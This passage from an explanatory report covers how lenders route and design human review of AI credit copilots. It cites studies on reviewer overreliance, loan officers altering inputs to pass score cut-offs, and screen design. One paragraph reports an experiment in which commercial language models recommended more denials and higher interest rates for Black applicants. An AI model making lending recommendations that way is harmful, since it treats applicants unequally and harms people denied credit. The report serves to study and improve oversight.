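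Staff turnover can make a shortcut permanent. If 15% of a team leaves each year, only about half of the original members remain after four years. Their replacements may never have underwritten a loan without the copilot, and they learn from colleagues what a normal check involves. If those colleagues have stopped opening leases, the check can disappear without anyone deciding to drop it. In an extreme case described in the robo-signing reviews, Wells Fargo gave its signers no training until October 2010, and one signer had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller.

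### When each person assumes another has checked

Extra reviewers can leave a lender with more errors. One reviewer who catches 60% of errors lets 40 out of 100 through. Three in a row, each catching 60% of the errors that reach them, let through about 6. But if each one relaxes because of the other two and catches only 20%, 51 errors get through, more than the single reviewer lets through. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The figure of 6 is also optimistic, because it assumes that an error missed by one person is no harder for the next to catch. If a memo omits a lease, and an underwriter, her manager and the credit committee all read that same memo, all three will probably miss the omission.

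A Bank of America manager told investigators that she trusted the vice president in charge of foreclosures when he said the information had already been verified and she only had to find the "Sign Here" sticker. Many of her colleagues testified that they relied on a system to ensure the documents were accurate, but the HUD Office of Inspector General notes that none of them could describe it effectively. Employees in India were supposed to verify the amounts owed, but staff could not explain how those employees did so.

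The bank's quality-control staff, who should have caught this, testified that they concentrated on whether name and title stamps were straight and legible. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies found weak internal auditing at all 14 servicers, and the few audits conducted missed the fundamental problems. Some servicers did not oversee the law firms that prepared their documents because they assumed that the investors who owned the loans were doing it.

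A copilot appears to add another check. The underwriter may assume that the software has checked the figures, while the team that validates the software assumes that an underwriter compares its output with the documents. Each assumption is reasonable on its own, but if both are wrong, nobody compares the $96,000 with the bakery's tax return.

### How a copilot outgrows its approved use

Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), an article for lawyers who advise lenders, describes how AI can become part of the credit decision without anyone deciding that it should. In its scenario, a bank buys a tool for financial spreading, which means entering a borrower's accounts in a standard format. The tool starts to flag how close borrowers are to breaching covenants, the conditions in their loan agreements, and then to draft parts of the credit memo. Portfolio managers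 come to rely on its alerts, and risk ratings begin to change with its output, but nobody has updated the credit policy, the bank's inventory of models or its testing programme.

This is a practitioner's illustration, and the article has no data on how many banks it fits. It is plausible because every step is small and useful, and none looks like a decision that needs approval. But the reviewer, who used to check whether software had copied figures correctly, is now checking a credit judgement, possibly with the same checklist and in the same time. Legal 500 adds that when alerts grow faster than the capacity to review them, managers can start to treat important warnings as background noise.

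A tool can also spread to new kinds of loan. Suppose a lender tested its copilot on loans to single-shop businesses and found it wrong in 4% of files. Staff then start using it for construction loans because it is convenient. It is wrong in 15% of those files, but nobody has measured this. Once construction loans make up 200 of every 1,000 files, the copilot is wrong in 62 files instead of 40, and 30 of the 62 are construction loans. Its accuracy on single-shop loans is unchanged, so a monitoring report that covers only those loans will show no model drift. Reviewers who learned that a quick look is enough for single-shop files will probably check construction loans just as quickly.

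### What people in German lending describe

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how an organisation shapes this kind of review. It examines German consumer lending up to about €1 million. After a roundtable with 13 experts, the team held 13 interviews with 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors, researchers, and staff of the credit bureau Schufa and the financial regulator BaFin. The team used these accounts to model the workflow, showing which person or system acts at each point, and refined the model after each round of research.

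In the process they describe, a scoring system gives each application a green, red or yellow light. Green means front-desk advisers should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the system can't reach a clear answer, so the adviser passes the file to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the system.

Züger and colleagues sort the influences on these people into three groups. Some come from outside the review itself, such as a shortage of skilled workers, the law and the lender's business strategy. Seven concern the people:

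- contact with applicants
- freedom to depart from the recommendation
- understanding of the scoring system
- incentives
- the way the lender treats mistakes
- experience
- how staff see their own profession

The remaining seven concern the technology: the quality of the data, the transparency of the system and its interface, who supervises it, whether it follows fixed rules or statistical patterns, how it escalates unusual cases, how complex the decisions are, and whether the lender records and corrects the system's errors.

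Staff who fear serious consequences for a wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the system's recommendation, because they would clearly be responsible if an override went badly. Staff also misunderstood the system. Some who used it every day called it AI, while managers explained that it followed simple rules, and even experts involved in lending sometimes greatly overestimated its abilities. People who misunderstand the system in this way are less able to notice when someone uses it on a loan it can't handle.

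Züger and colleagues also identify what people are there to do, starting from nine roles for humans in automated systems that the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues set out in 2023. Front-desk advisers mainly help applicants enter their information properly (the interface role) and correct the system's mistakes (the corrective role). Risk analysts have a resilience role, which originally meant taking over when a system fails. Züger and colleagues widen it to include the yellow-light cases, in which the system works as intended but hands the decision to a person.

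They also propose a new role, special case handling, for applications that the system can't represent. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The money easily covered the gap, but the system would have treated him as an applicant with no income. Another interviewee recalled an employee processing a home loan for parents on parental leave entirely by hand. Such work takes time, so employees with a tight quota would probably drop it early. The lender might not notice, because the effect would be to turn away sound borrowers.

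The interviews can't establish how much each of these influences matters, because Züger and colleagues did not rank them or measure decisions, errors or defaults. The systems were rule-based, so the results may not apply to machine-learning scores or drafted memos. Bank employees also have a reason to describe their own judgement as indispensable, though one adviser recalled colleagues who refused a customer because the bank had once had a default in the same industry. The study is most useful as a list of things to examine in a lender's own process. Its most practical suggestion is to appoint someone to oversee the whole decision process and explain it to everyone involved, which would also make it harder for each person to assume that another has checked.

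### Changing the inputs to get an approval

Forbidding overrides may not solve these problems, because loan officers can still change the information used to calculate the score. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examines 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank from May 2008 to June 2010. Loan officers entered each applicant's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). It automatically rejected anyone whose rating was worse than a cut-off. Officers could not overrule the system, but they could change the details and request a new rating.

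The loan officers had reason to do so because a bonus worth up to 25% of their salary depended on the volume and terms of their loans, not on whether borrowers repaid. The bank also ranked officers against each other at least weekly. In January 2009 it tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left sales targets unchanged, so officers had to meet them with fewer eligible customers.

In one case from May 2009, an officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, a rejection. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the rating improved to 11. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, and the application was rejected again. The officer put the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

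Repeated attempts can also be honest corrections of typing errors, so Berg and colleagues looked at where they occurred and what happened to the loans. The extra attempts clustered just beyond the cut-off and moved when the cut-off moved. After the change, applications that first received a 12 had 0.83 more attempts on average than before. Loans that only just passed also defaulted more often within a year if the officer had made several attempts:

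| Loans at the cut-off rating | Default rate with one or two attempts | Default rate with more than two |
|---|---|---|
| Until December 2008 (rating 14) | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| From January 2009 (rating 11) | 7.83% | 10.11% |

The gap was statistically significant only at the cut-off rating, where extra attempts could turn a rejection into an approval. Defaults were also higher when officers re-entered details quickly and when they had reduced the customer's recorded debts or costs. It is easier to leave out debts or costs than to invent income. This pattern strongly suggests manipulation, though it can't prove what happened on any single loan. The published version, Berg and colleagues' *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), reports that the practice was widespread, that low performers manipulated more towards the end of the year, and that the incentives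 reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

This is workflow drift, because the officers departed from the approved procedure, but it is not overreliance, because they were paying close attention to the system and introduced the error themselves. Some may have believed that the cut-off was too strict for a particular customer and, with no legitimate way to override it, could get around it only by changing the inputs. Judging by the defaults, though, the first rating was probably more accurate on average.

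Training reviewers to be more alert would not stop officers from manipulating inputs, and an officer who does so might well find every planted error in a test. The override rate would not reveal the problem either, because it was zero by design. The bank needed to change what it paid bonuses for, or take data entry away from the people who earned them. It also needed to look at the earlier attempts for each application. Its official systems kept only the last one. A separate risk-management system had stored them all, but most loan officers did not know this, and the bank's risk managers had rarely used the system.

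## Deciding which loan files need human review

Reviewers have limited time, and checking a file is worthwhile only if it is likely to improve the decision. Accepting the copilot's recommendation unread does no harm on a file where the reviewer would have agreed with it, or would have replaced a right recommendation with a wrong one. A lender worried about falling override rates should first find out on which files its reviewers' overrides lead to better decisions.

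### What a month of review is worth

A fictional lender's copilot makes 1,000 recommendations a month, 50 of them wrong. Reviewers read every file, correct 30 of the wrong recommendations and override 50 correct ones. Each correction saves the lender $2,000 on average. A false override costs it $400, mostly in lost profit on good loans that it declines or shrinks. Each review costs $20 in staff time.

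| | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 30 | +$2,000 | +$60,000 |
| False overrides | 50 | −$400 | −$20,000 |
| Reviews | 1,000 | −$20 | −$20,000 |
| Net gain | | | +$20,000 |

Review raises the number of wrong decisions here from 50 to 70, because reviewers miss 20 of the original errors and add 50 by overriding correct decisions. Review is still worthwhile, since catching one error does as much good as five false overrides do harm.

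The lender gains nothing from review if the reviewers catch only 20 errors, a catch rate of 40%, and loses $20,000 a month if they catch only 10. It also gains nothing if they still catch 30 errors but make 100 false overrides.

Files differ widely within these totals. Three studies of real lending suggest where people improve decisions and where they make them worse.

### Car loans, where the automated system did better

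*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studied a large American lender that buys car loans from dealers. Its borrowers are risky and pay about 19% interest a year on average. From 2013, the lender randomly assigned each application to a human underwriter or to an automated system that made the whole decision. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans.

The automated system's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans and had a 6.8% lower default rate. In slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues reported that the underwriters' loans earned 26.4% on the money invested, and that the system's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more and had a default rate 1.6 points lower. The system also charged 0.44 points more interest.

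The automated system and the underwriters did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The system's advantage was largest on loans whose outcome was hard to predict and on loans just below a limit the lender had set. If a high-risk borrower wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value, the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge a higher rate. Underwriters approved many risky borrowers just under that limit, at low rates that helped them outbid other lenders. Among these loans, the automated system's default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters', and its profit advantage grew to 27.9%.

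The system was simple. Jansen and colleagues describe it as an equation with coefficients from a regression. The underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into a few risk tiers, with one rate for each tier. Some of the gap may come from crude guidelines and from the pressure to win bids, which a lender could change without automating anything. About two in five of the loans were still running when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues estimated part of the profit. But they found nearly the same gap (2.5 points) among the 18,887 loans whose full term had passed.

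The experiment compared software working alone with underwriters who never saw its recommendations, so the results don't show what a reviewer would have added to the system's decisions. But they do cast doubt on the common practice of automating easy files and sending hard ones to people. Human review may be the wrong choice for files that are hard because many figures interact.

### Trade credit, where discretion helped with obscure borrowers

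The second experiment did combine people with a tool. Suppliers often deliver goods and let the customer pay later, which makes them lenders. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, which uses a neural network to give suppliers a credit score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. In late 2018 they gave a random half of 428 suppliers a slider to adjust the recommended limit, and told them to use it to reflect their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the recommendation, but some could still depart from it under their employers' rules, so the experiment compares more discretion with less.

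Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommendations by 18% relative to suppliers without it. They moved credit between customers, making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, without lending more in total. Late payment fell by 13% more in their portfolios than in the comparison group.

The whole improvement came from private firms that published no accounts and had no social media presence. For listed companies, and for private firms with a Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter account, the extra discretion made no measurable difference to payment. It made late payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. Total orders also grew faster for the suppliers with the slider, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. The order data don't show which customers the growth came from.

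These results cover only two months of payments. Costello and colleagues also did not preregister the customer groups they compared, though they chose the groups from existing theory. A supplier probably knows more about its customers than a bank does, since it sees their orders every month. A tool built today may also have data on firms that were obscure in 2018. The general finding that discretion helps when the tool has little information and the person knows more seems most likely to carry over.

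### Small-business loans in China

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines the process closest to the review step that most lenders use. The lender it studied, in Zhejiang province, used only loan officers until 2020 and then let software decide every application. It brought officers back in mid-2023 because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, and it could no longer charge enough to cover the riskiest loans. It also wanted to reach more small businesses for which soft information mattered.

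The lender's copilot uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve the loan, along with an amount, interest rate and term. The lender then assigns the file at random to a loan officer, who talks online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and with the colleague who took the application. The officer makes the final decision and writes down the reasons.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers were more generous than the copilot on every term:

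| Average | Copilot's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Length | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

The copilot had recommended rejecting 60.9% of these loans. Chen and colleagues measured the officers' contribution as the profit on each loan minus the profit they estimated for the copilot's terms, divided by the amount the borrower drew. The average gain was 0.209% of the amount drawn, before subtracting the officers' pay, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. In about 43% of loans, the officer's terms were worth less than the copilot's.

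That 43% is not a rate of false overrides, because a loan can earn less than expected even when the decision was sound on the facts at the time, and nobody observed what the loan would have earned on the copilot's terms.

### How much depends on the assumptions

An example from Chen and colleagues' appendix shows how the estimate works and how fragile it can be. The copilot recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%. The officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%, and the borrower drew 100,000 yuan, which earned the lender 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assume the borrower would have drawn half as much with half the limit. The copilot's terms would have earned 3,491 yuan on that 50,000 yuan, so the officer appears to have added 2.44% of the 100,000 yuan drawn.

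But the copilot's limit would have covered the full 100,000 yuan. If the borrower had drawn that much, the lender would have earned about 6,982 yuan on the copilot's terms, and the officer's decision would have cost the lender 1.05%.

Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that each extra yuan in an applicant's limit goes with about 0.90 yuan of extra borrowing. The link may exist partly because officers, who have just spoken to the applicants, give higher limits to those who need more money. If so, a lower limit would not have reduced borrowing by as much as the calculation implies.

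Loans that the copilot would have rejected are harder to assess. Chen and colleagues assume that the lender would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate. They also assume that this other borrower would have repaid exactly as the real one did, so the copilot gets no credit for turning away a bad risk. About 16% of the borrowers in the sample fell ten days or more behind at some point, but few of them cost the lender any principal, because it collects debts forcefully and China has no personal bankruptcy. Where defaults cost more, the same assumption could considerably overstate the officers' performance relative to the copilot's.

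The assumed interest rate matters too. Using the previous month's average for rejected loans lowers the copilot's average rate from 18.15% to 16.39%. In Chen and colleagues' regressions, a percentage point of interest corresponds to about 0.48% of the amount drawn. A rough calculation using the copilot's own rates therefore turns the average gain of 0.2% into a loss of about 0.6%. However, some borrowers would have refused to pay 18%, and this would have reduced the copilot's profit.

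Chen and colleagues tried other assumptions about interest rates, default and the amount drawn. They report how these assumptions changed the comparisons between groups of loans but give no new overall average. The 0.209% is therefore weak evidence that officers add value overall. The comparisons between groups are more useful for routing, because most of the errors in the estimate affect both sides of a comparison.

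The data also contain only approved loans, and the company says its officers rarely rejected an application that the copilot had approved. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well officers catch wrong approvals, such as the bakery's, even though that is a large part of what review is for.

### When officers added value and when they lost it

For each feature, the table shows how much the officers' contribution differs between loans with that feature and other loans, in percentage points of the amount drawn.

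| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention family support for the borrower | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or an odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Notes are among the longest quarter | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +0.22 |
| Officer approved it in the busiest hours of the day | 25.6% | −0.23 |
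| Officer approved it just before or after a holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 |
| Officer asked for documents the copilot had already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Application came through staff in a remote province | 12.6% | −0.60 |
| Officer was behind on approvals that day | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |

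The top rows are soft information. For example, one officer recorded that a borrower's debts had risen because of a renovation of the family home, which was now finished. The copilot had data on the debts but not the explanation. The effects are modest and may be partly circular, since an officer who has decided to lend far more than the copilot recommended has reason to write a longer justification.

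Sales pressure worsened officers' changes to the copilot's terms more than fatigue did. The company displays each officer's approvals on a large screen in the meeting room, and officers who had fallen behind made worse changes. The results for busy hours and holidays are consistent with fatigue, but both effects are small, and busy hours and holidays are only indirect measures of fatigue.

The largest loss was on borrowers with debts elsewhere. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that officers distrust the copilot even where it has the advantage, and quote one officer who believed ten years' experience gave officers better judgement than the model. A simpler explanation is that people are worse than software at working out how several debts interact, which would match the car-loan results. Either way, these officers lost money by going against the copilot on files where its data were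 good.

Until July 2024 the company evaluated officers mainly on how many loans they approved. It then began giving equal weight to the default rate on their approvals over the previous 12 months. Afterwards the loss on borrowers from the officer's own province shrank from 1.57 to 0.31 points, and the gain where notes mentioned family support grew from 0.20 to 0.79. But the loss among officers who were behind on approvals grew from 0.60 to 0.94 points, and a loss of 0.60 appeared in the busiest hours, when there had been none before. The loss on borrowers with other debts also grew.

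Paying for quality seems to have reduced favouritism and improved the use of soft information, but also made officers more inclined to second-guess good advice. This was a before-and-after comparison without a control group. At about the same time, the company separated the department that approves loans from the one that brings in applicants, so the new evaluation may not have caused all of these changes.

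A lender should not copy the table into its routing software, because the twelve features, combined with the month, the industry and the officer, explain only about 3% of the variation in results. The features are somewhat useful for describing groups of loans but of very little use for judging a single file.

### What American mortgage data add

In American mortgage lending, an automated underwriting system issues a recommendation and the lender makes the final decision, so researchers could in principle use the records to check which overrides were right. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) had both the recommendations and the decisions for *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* In a 2021 version of the paper, they note that lenders often impose tougher standards than the automated systems do. In Zhejiang, by contrast, officers mostly overrode towards approval. Bhutta and colleagues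 were studying discrimination, however, and did not test whether the American lenders' extra caution prevented losses.

Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, examined a major automated system that had restricted algorithmic evaluation for some applicants because of unreliable data. When the system dropped the restriction, more people got mortgages, without any noticeable effect on credit risk. Keeping files with questionable data away from the tool is therefore not necessarily safer, and doubts about data quality are a reason to test the tool on those files.

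### Rules for routing files

The sums for the fictional lender work for any group of files. Reviewing a group pays when

error rate × catch rate × saving per catch > (1 − error rate) × false override rate × loss per false override + cost of a review.

Here the error rate is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and the false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers override. For the fictional lender, with a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of about 5%, review pays if the copilot's error rate is above about 3.4%. On loans where a catch saves five times as much and a false override costs five times as much, the threshold falls only to about 2.1%. The reviewer's time hardly matters on large loans, but the cost of false overrides rises with the value of catches.

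Suppose the lender now splits the month's files into two groups. Most are standard renewals. The rest involve something the copilot has no data on, such as the bakery's second shop.

| | Standard files | Files with facts outside the data |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 700 | 300 |
| Wrong recommendations | 5 | 45 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers correct | 3 | 27 |
| False overrides | 35 | 15 |
| Net gain from review | −$22,000 | +$42,000 |

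Reviewing everything earns $20,000, and reviewing only the second group earns $42,000. Reviewing only the second group lets three more errors through each month, but the lender avoids 35 false overrides and saves $14,000 in staff time. It could spend $6,000 of that to double the review time for each of the 300 remaining files, which would pay for itself if reviewers caught more than three additional errors. About one in seven of the files they review would contain an error, instead of one in twenty, which should make errors easier to notice.

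The lender needs to keep checking a random sample of the standard files, or it won't find out if the copilot gets worse on them. Reviewing 70 a month would cost about $2,200 in this example. Because errors are so rare, a sample that size would reveal only a large change. It would contain one wrong recommendation every two months at the present error rate, and about seven a month if the rate rose to 10%.

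The evidence supports something like the following division, though the strength of the support varies:

| Kind of file | Route | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Complete data, of a type on which the lender has tested the copilot | Accept the recommendation and review a random sample | People and software did about equally well on simple car loans |
| Many interacting figures, all of them in the data | A reviewer checks that the inputs are right but leaves the risk estimate alone | The car-loan experiment, and the Chinese borrowers with several debts |
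| Little data, or a fact that needs explaining | A reviewer talks to the applicant and may change the decision | The trade-credit experiment, and officers' notes in China |
| A type of loan on which nobody has tested the copilot | Review every file until the lender knows the error rate | The arithmetic above |

The second row needs care because correcting a figure is different from overriding the score. An underwriter who finds the insurance payout in the bakery's tax return should correct the $96,000 and run the score again, not leave the figures as they are and override the score because the business feels risky.

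Facts about the file, such as a new location, a missing document, or income that jumped in one year, are safer triggers for human review than the copilot's own confidence. Low confidence can flag a misread figure, but it may not flag a lease the copilot never received. Loan officers at the European bank altered applicants' details to pass a cut-off, so someone who earns a bonus on the loan should not record these facts.

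Who gets the file and when also matters. The Chinese results suggest two changes that are easy to arrange. Officers would not review applicants they have ties to, and difficult files would not go to someone who is behind on a daily count.

### Fairness and appeal

The formula includes only the lender's gains and losses. If the copilot recommends declining a sound applicant whose loan would have earned the lender $300, catching the error is worth only $300 in the formula, so a routing rule that maximises profit will send few declines to a reviewer. But the applicant may lose a shop or a home. To account for that harm, a lender can put a higher value on catching wrong declines, or review a minimum share of declines even when the reviews lose money.

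A lender should not assume that a human reviewer will be fairer than the tool. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues studied the Paycheck Protection Program, a US pandemic loan scheme in which lenders carried no credit risk. Black-owned firms got their loans mainly from automated fintech lenders, especially in areas with high racial animus, and traditional banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their own procedures.

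The tool may also be unfair. *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) describes a Lehigh University experiment in which leading commercial language models evaluated loan applications. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants.

The automated systems in Bhutta and colleagues' mortgage data are not given applicants' race. Minority applicants were still less likely to get a favourable recommendation, because they tended to have lower credit scores and more debt relative to their assets. Differences in measured risk explained most of the gap in lenders' denials. The remaining gap was 1 to 2 percentage points, and at least part of it came from risk factors the researchers could not observe directly. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that unequal treatment has played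 a smaller part in recent years than earlier research suggested. They also warn, according to the ABA Banking Journal, that the data would not capture lenders who discourage people from applying, and that discrimination could return if enforcement weakened.

A reviewer can't see this kind of bias in a single file. The decision on a Black applicant may look reasonable until someone compares it with the decision on an otherwise identical white applicant. A lender has to compare many files or submit matched test applications to find unequal treatment, and reading each file more carefully is a poor substitute. Soft information can itself cause unfairness. Officers in Zhejiang gave weight to referrals from existing clients, which a newcomer who knows no clients can't get.

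Human review has a clearer advantage when an applicant disputes a decision. The applicant often has information the copilot lacked, such as a signed lease renewal, and a strong reason to provide it. Appeals can therefore be worth reviewing even if the lender considers only its own finances. Reviewing 30 appeals at $20 each costs $600, which the lender would recover from two successful appeals worth $300 each. But people appeal only if they suspect a mistake and think appealing will help, so the lender still needs to review some uncontested declines.

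## Designing the review step so that people judge for themselves

Sending the right files to reviewers achieves little if the screen's design leads them to adopt the copilot's answer without judging for themselves. A lender can choose what reviewers see first, how the tool presents its score and reasons, which facts they must verify, and how much work an override takes. These choices all affect review time, and some that reduce overreliance may also increase false overrides.

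### Recording a judgement first

The bakery's reviewer could start with the tax return and the lease. She would write down the cash available for debt payments, the biggest risk and a provisional decision, and only then see "Approve, $250,000, ratio 1.28". Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, because it interrupts automatic acceptance. According to research summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), such steps reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in experiments with one-off decisions.

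One reason is anchoring. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw a suggested number either before or after the background information, then made an estimate. On a scale from 0 (the suggested number) to 1 (the true value), their estimates averaged 0.51 when the number came first and 0.68 when it came last. For the bakery's ratio, where the copilot's figure is 1.28 and the right one is 1.04, this would put the average estimate at about 1.16 if reviewers saw the copilot's figure first and 1.12 if they saw it last. The paper's reported effect size is smaller than its averages imply, so I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

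Another reason is that the lender gets two opinions to combine. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) argues that a person who works out an answer alone and then combines it with the AI's will on average do better than either, even without reading the AI's explanation. This depends on the person and the AI making different mistakes. A reviewer who bases her first judgement on the copilot's extracted $96,000 repeats its error, so she has to work from the documents. The two opinions also need to be similarly accurate. A simple average of two independent, unbiased estimates beats the better one only if the worse one's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the better one's.

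*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) found that showing loan specialists the application before the AI score, rather than after it, made no systematic difference to their decisions. The experiment had 149 American specialists judge applications with the help of the score, and randomly varied which came first. Asking for an estimate before showing the second item made no systematic difference either. Only 10% of cases showed the score first, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The specialists also tended to give the score too little weight, so there was little anchoring on it to remove.

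The tool still influences people who first make an independent judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists' final estimates were about halfway between their own independent estimates and the AI's, and the AI influenced them more under time pressure. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

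In the 21-minute check described earlier, having the reviewer judge first mostly changes the order of the tasks. Writing down three answers might add 2 minutes, which would cut a day's work from 20 files to 18. Rebuilding the whole cash flow by hand would take far longer and cancel much of the time the copilot saves. The most likely failure is a token answer, where the reviewer types "approve" to reach the next screen and then accepts whatever it shows. Locking the first answer keeps her from changing it later, but she can still enter it without thinking.

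Even so, a first answer is useful as a record. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) explains that when a final decision matches the AI's recommendation, nobody can tell whether the AI influenced it unless the person made a choice before seeing the recommendation. But workers can also see from this record that someone is tracking how often they adopt the AI's advice, and some may reject good advice to look independent. A lender should therefore make clear that changing one's mind is acceptable.

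### Showing a category instead of a score

Dreyfuss and Hoong's main proposal is calibrated coarsening, which replaces a continuous score with a few categories whose boundaries are chosen deliberately. This gives people less information, but it can improve their decisions when they give the score the wrong weight.

Suppose a tool estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, and the lender should approve anyone above 50%. The tool already uses everything the reviewer knows, so she would do best to follow it, but she averages its score with her own impression. Scores above 50% average 75%, and scores below 50% average 25%. If she sees only "above 50%" or "below 50%", she uses the matching average in place of the exact score.

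| Tool's score | Her impression | Her estimate with the exact score | Her estimate with the category | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 45%, decline | 52.5%, approve | Approve |
| 40% | 70% | 55%, approve | 47.5%, decline | Decline |
| 85% | 20% | 52.5%, approve | 47.5%, decline | Approve |

The category corrects her first two decisions but makes the third one wrong, because it hides how strong the 85% was. Showing a category instead of a percentage helps overall if files like the first two are more common than files like the third.

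The boundary should usually be the score at which a lender relying on the tool alone would switch from declining to approving. This score equals the loss on a bad loan divided by the sum of that loss and the profit on a good loan. If the loss and profit are equal, the boundary is 50%. If a bad loan costs $18,000 and a good one earns $2,000, it is 18,000 / 20,000 = 90%. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that this boundary is close to the best one if small shifts in it would change few people's willingness to follow the message, and if the people who follow the message see similar applicants to those who don't.

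They tested the idea in late 2024. The specialists, who had 12 years' experience on average, saw simplified versions of real applications whose outcomes were known. After a practice round, each judged ten applications in each of five conditions and earned ten cents for every correct decision.

| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The application alone | 67.8% |
| The application and the exact probability | 69.8% |
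| The application and "above" or "below" 30% | 68.8% |
| The application and "above" or "below" 50% | 73.8% |
| The application and "above" or "below" 70% | 66.6% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the AI would have been right 82% of the time. Applications took an average of 42.6 seconds each with the 50% category, about 3 seconds less than with the exact probability. With the wrong boundaries, people did no better than they did without AI. When the specialists chose their own boundary, many set it above 50%, so a lender shouldn't simply let reviewers choose the boundary.

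The specialists in the experiment had no information that the AI lacked, and their main error was overruling it when it was right. Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory predicts that categories can also help people who trust a tool too much, but their data can't confirm this. If a lender's reviewers already accept nearly everything, a coarse label like "above" could make them check even less. Dreyfuss and Hoong also cite a study of online fact-checkers in which categories did no better than full scores.

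A third category may suit lending better. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems return results such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" or "Ineligible", and a lender could reserve a middle category for files where a person's judgement is most likely to matter. A risk score can also determine the kind of check. *Out of Balance?* describes a lender whose guidelines recommend either a video call or a face-to-face meeting with the applicant, depending on the score.

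The screen can highlight facts as well as scores. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* found that loan officers process financial data much less well than a machine-learning model, but use striking figures, such as a large jump in cash flow, as red flags when deciding where to gather soft information. Highlighting the jump in the bakery's income might prompt the reviewer to ask about the insurance payout. But the reviewer may then look only at what the software highlights.

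### Reasons that help reviewers spot a wrong recommendation

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) tested whether showing an algorithm's reasons helps people who evaluate real loan applications. In their field experiment, evaluators saw either limited or rich information about the applicant, with or without the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the gain varied across these four conditions.

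In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that seeing the rationale did not make evaluators disagree with the algorithm much more often, but it made their overrides more selective and more likely to improve the decision. Evaluators benefited from noticing "self-contradiction", where the factors the algorithm highlights don't fit together or don't fit the case. In an invented example, an algorithm recommends declining a borrower as too risky but lists a spotless repayment history and falling debts as its main reasons.

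Without the rationale, an evaluator who disagrees knows only that her opinion differs from the algorithm's. Wang and colleagues found that such differences led to more disagreement but did not improve the joint decisions. A contradiction is more useful because it is evidence about the algorithm's reasoning on that file.

They also found that the effect of disagreement was not a straight line, and Lu says that too much of it made decisions worse. The reason is easy to see with a tool that is wrong in 100 of 1,000 files. If reviewers first override the files with the clearest warning signs, most of those overrides will be right. As they go on to weaker signs, they meet more files on which the tool was right. The numbers below are made up:

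| Overrides | Errors corrected | False overrides | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 35 | 15 | 80 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 200 | 65 | 135 | 170 |

Setting a target for the override rate would therefore be a poor way to encourage independent judgement. Lu reports that the well-chosen overrides in the field experiment mainly led to approvals for qualified applicants whom the algorithm would have rejected, without significantly increasing risky approvals.

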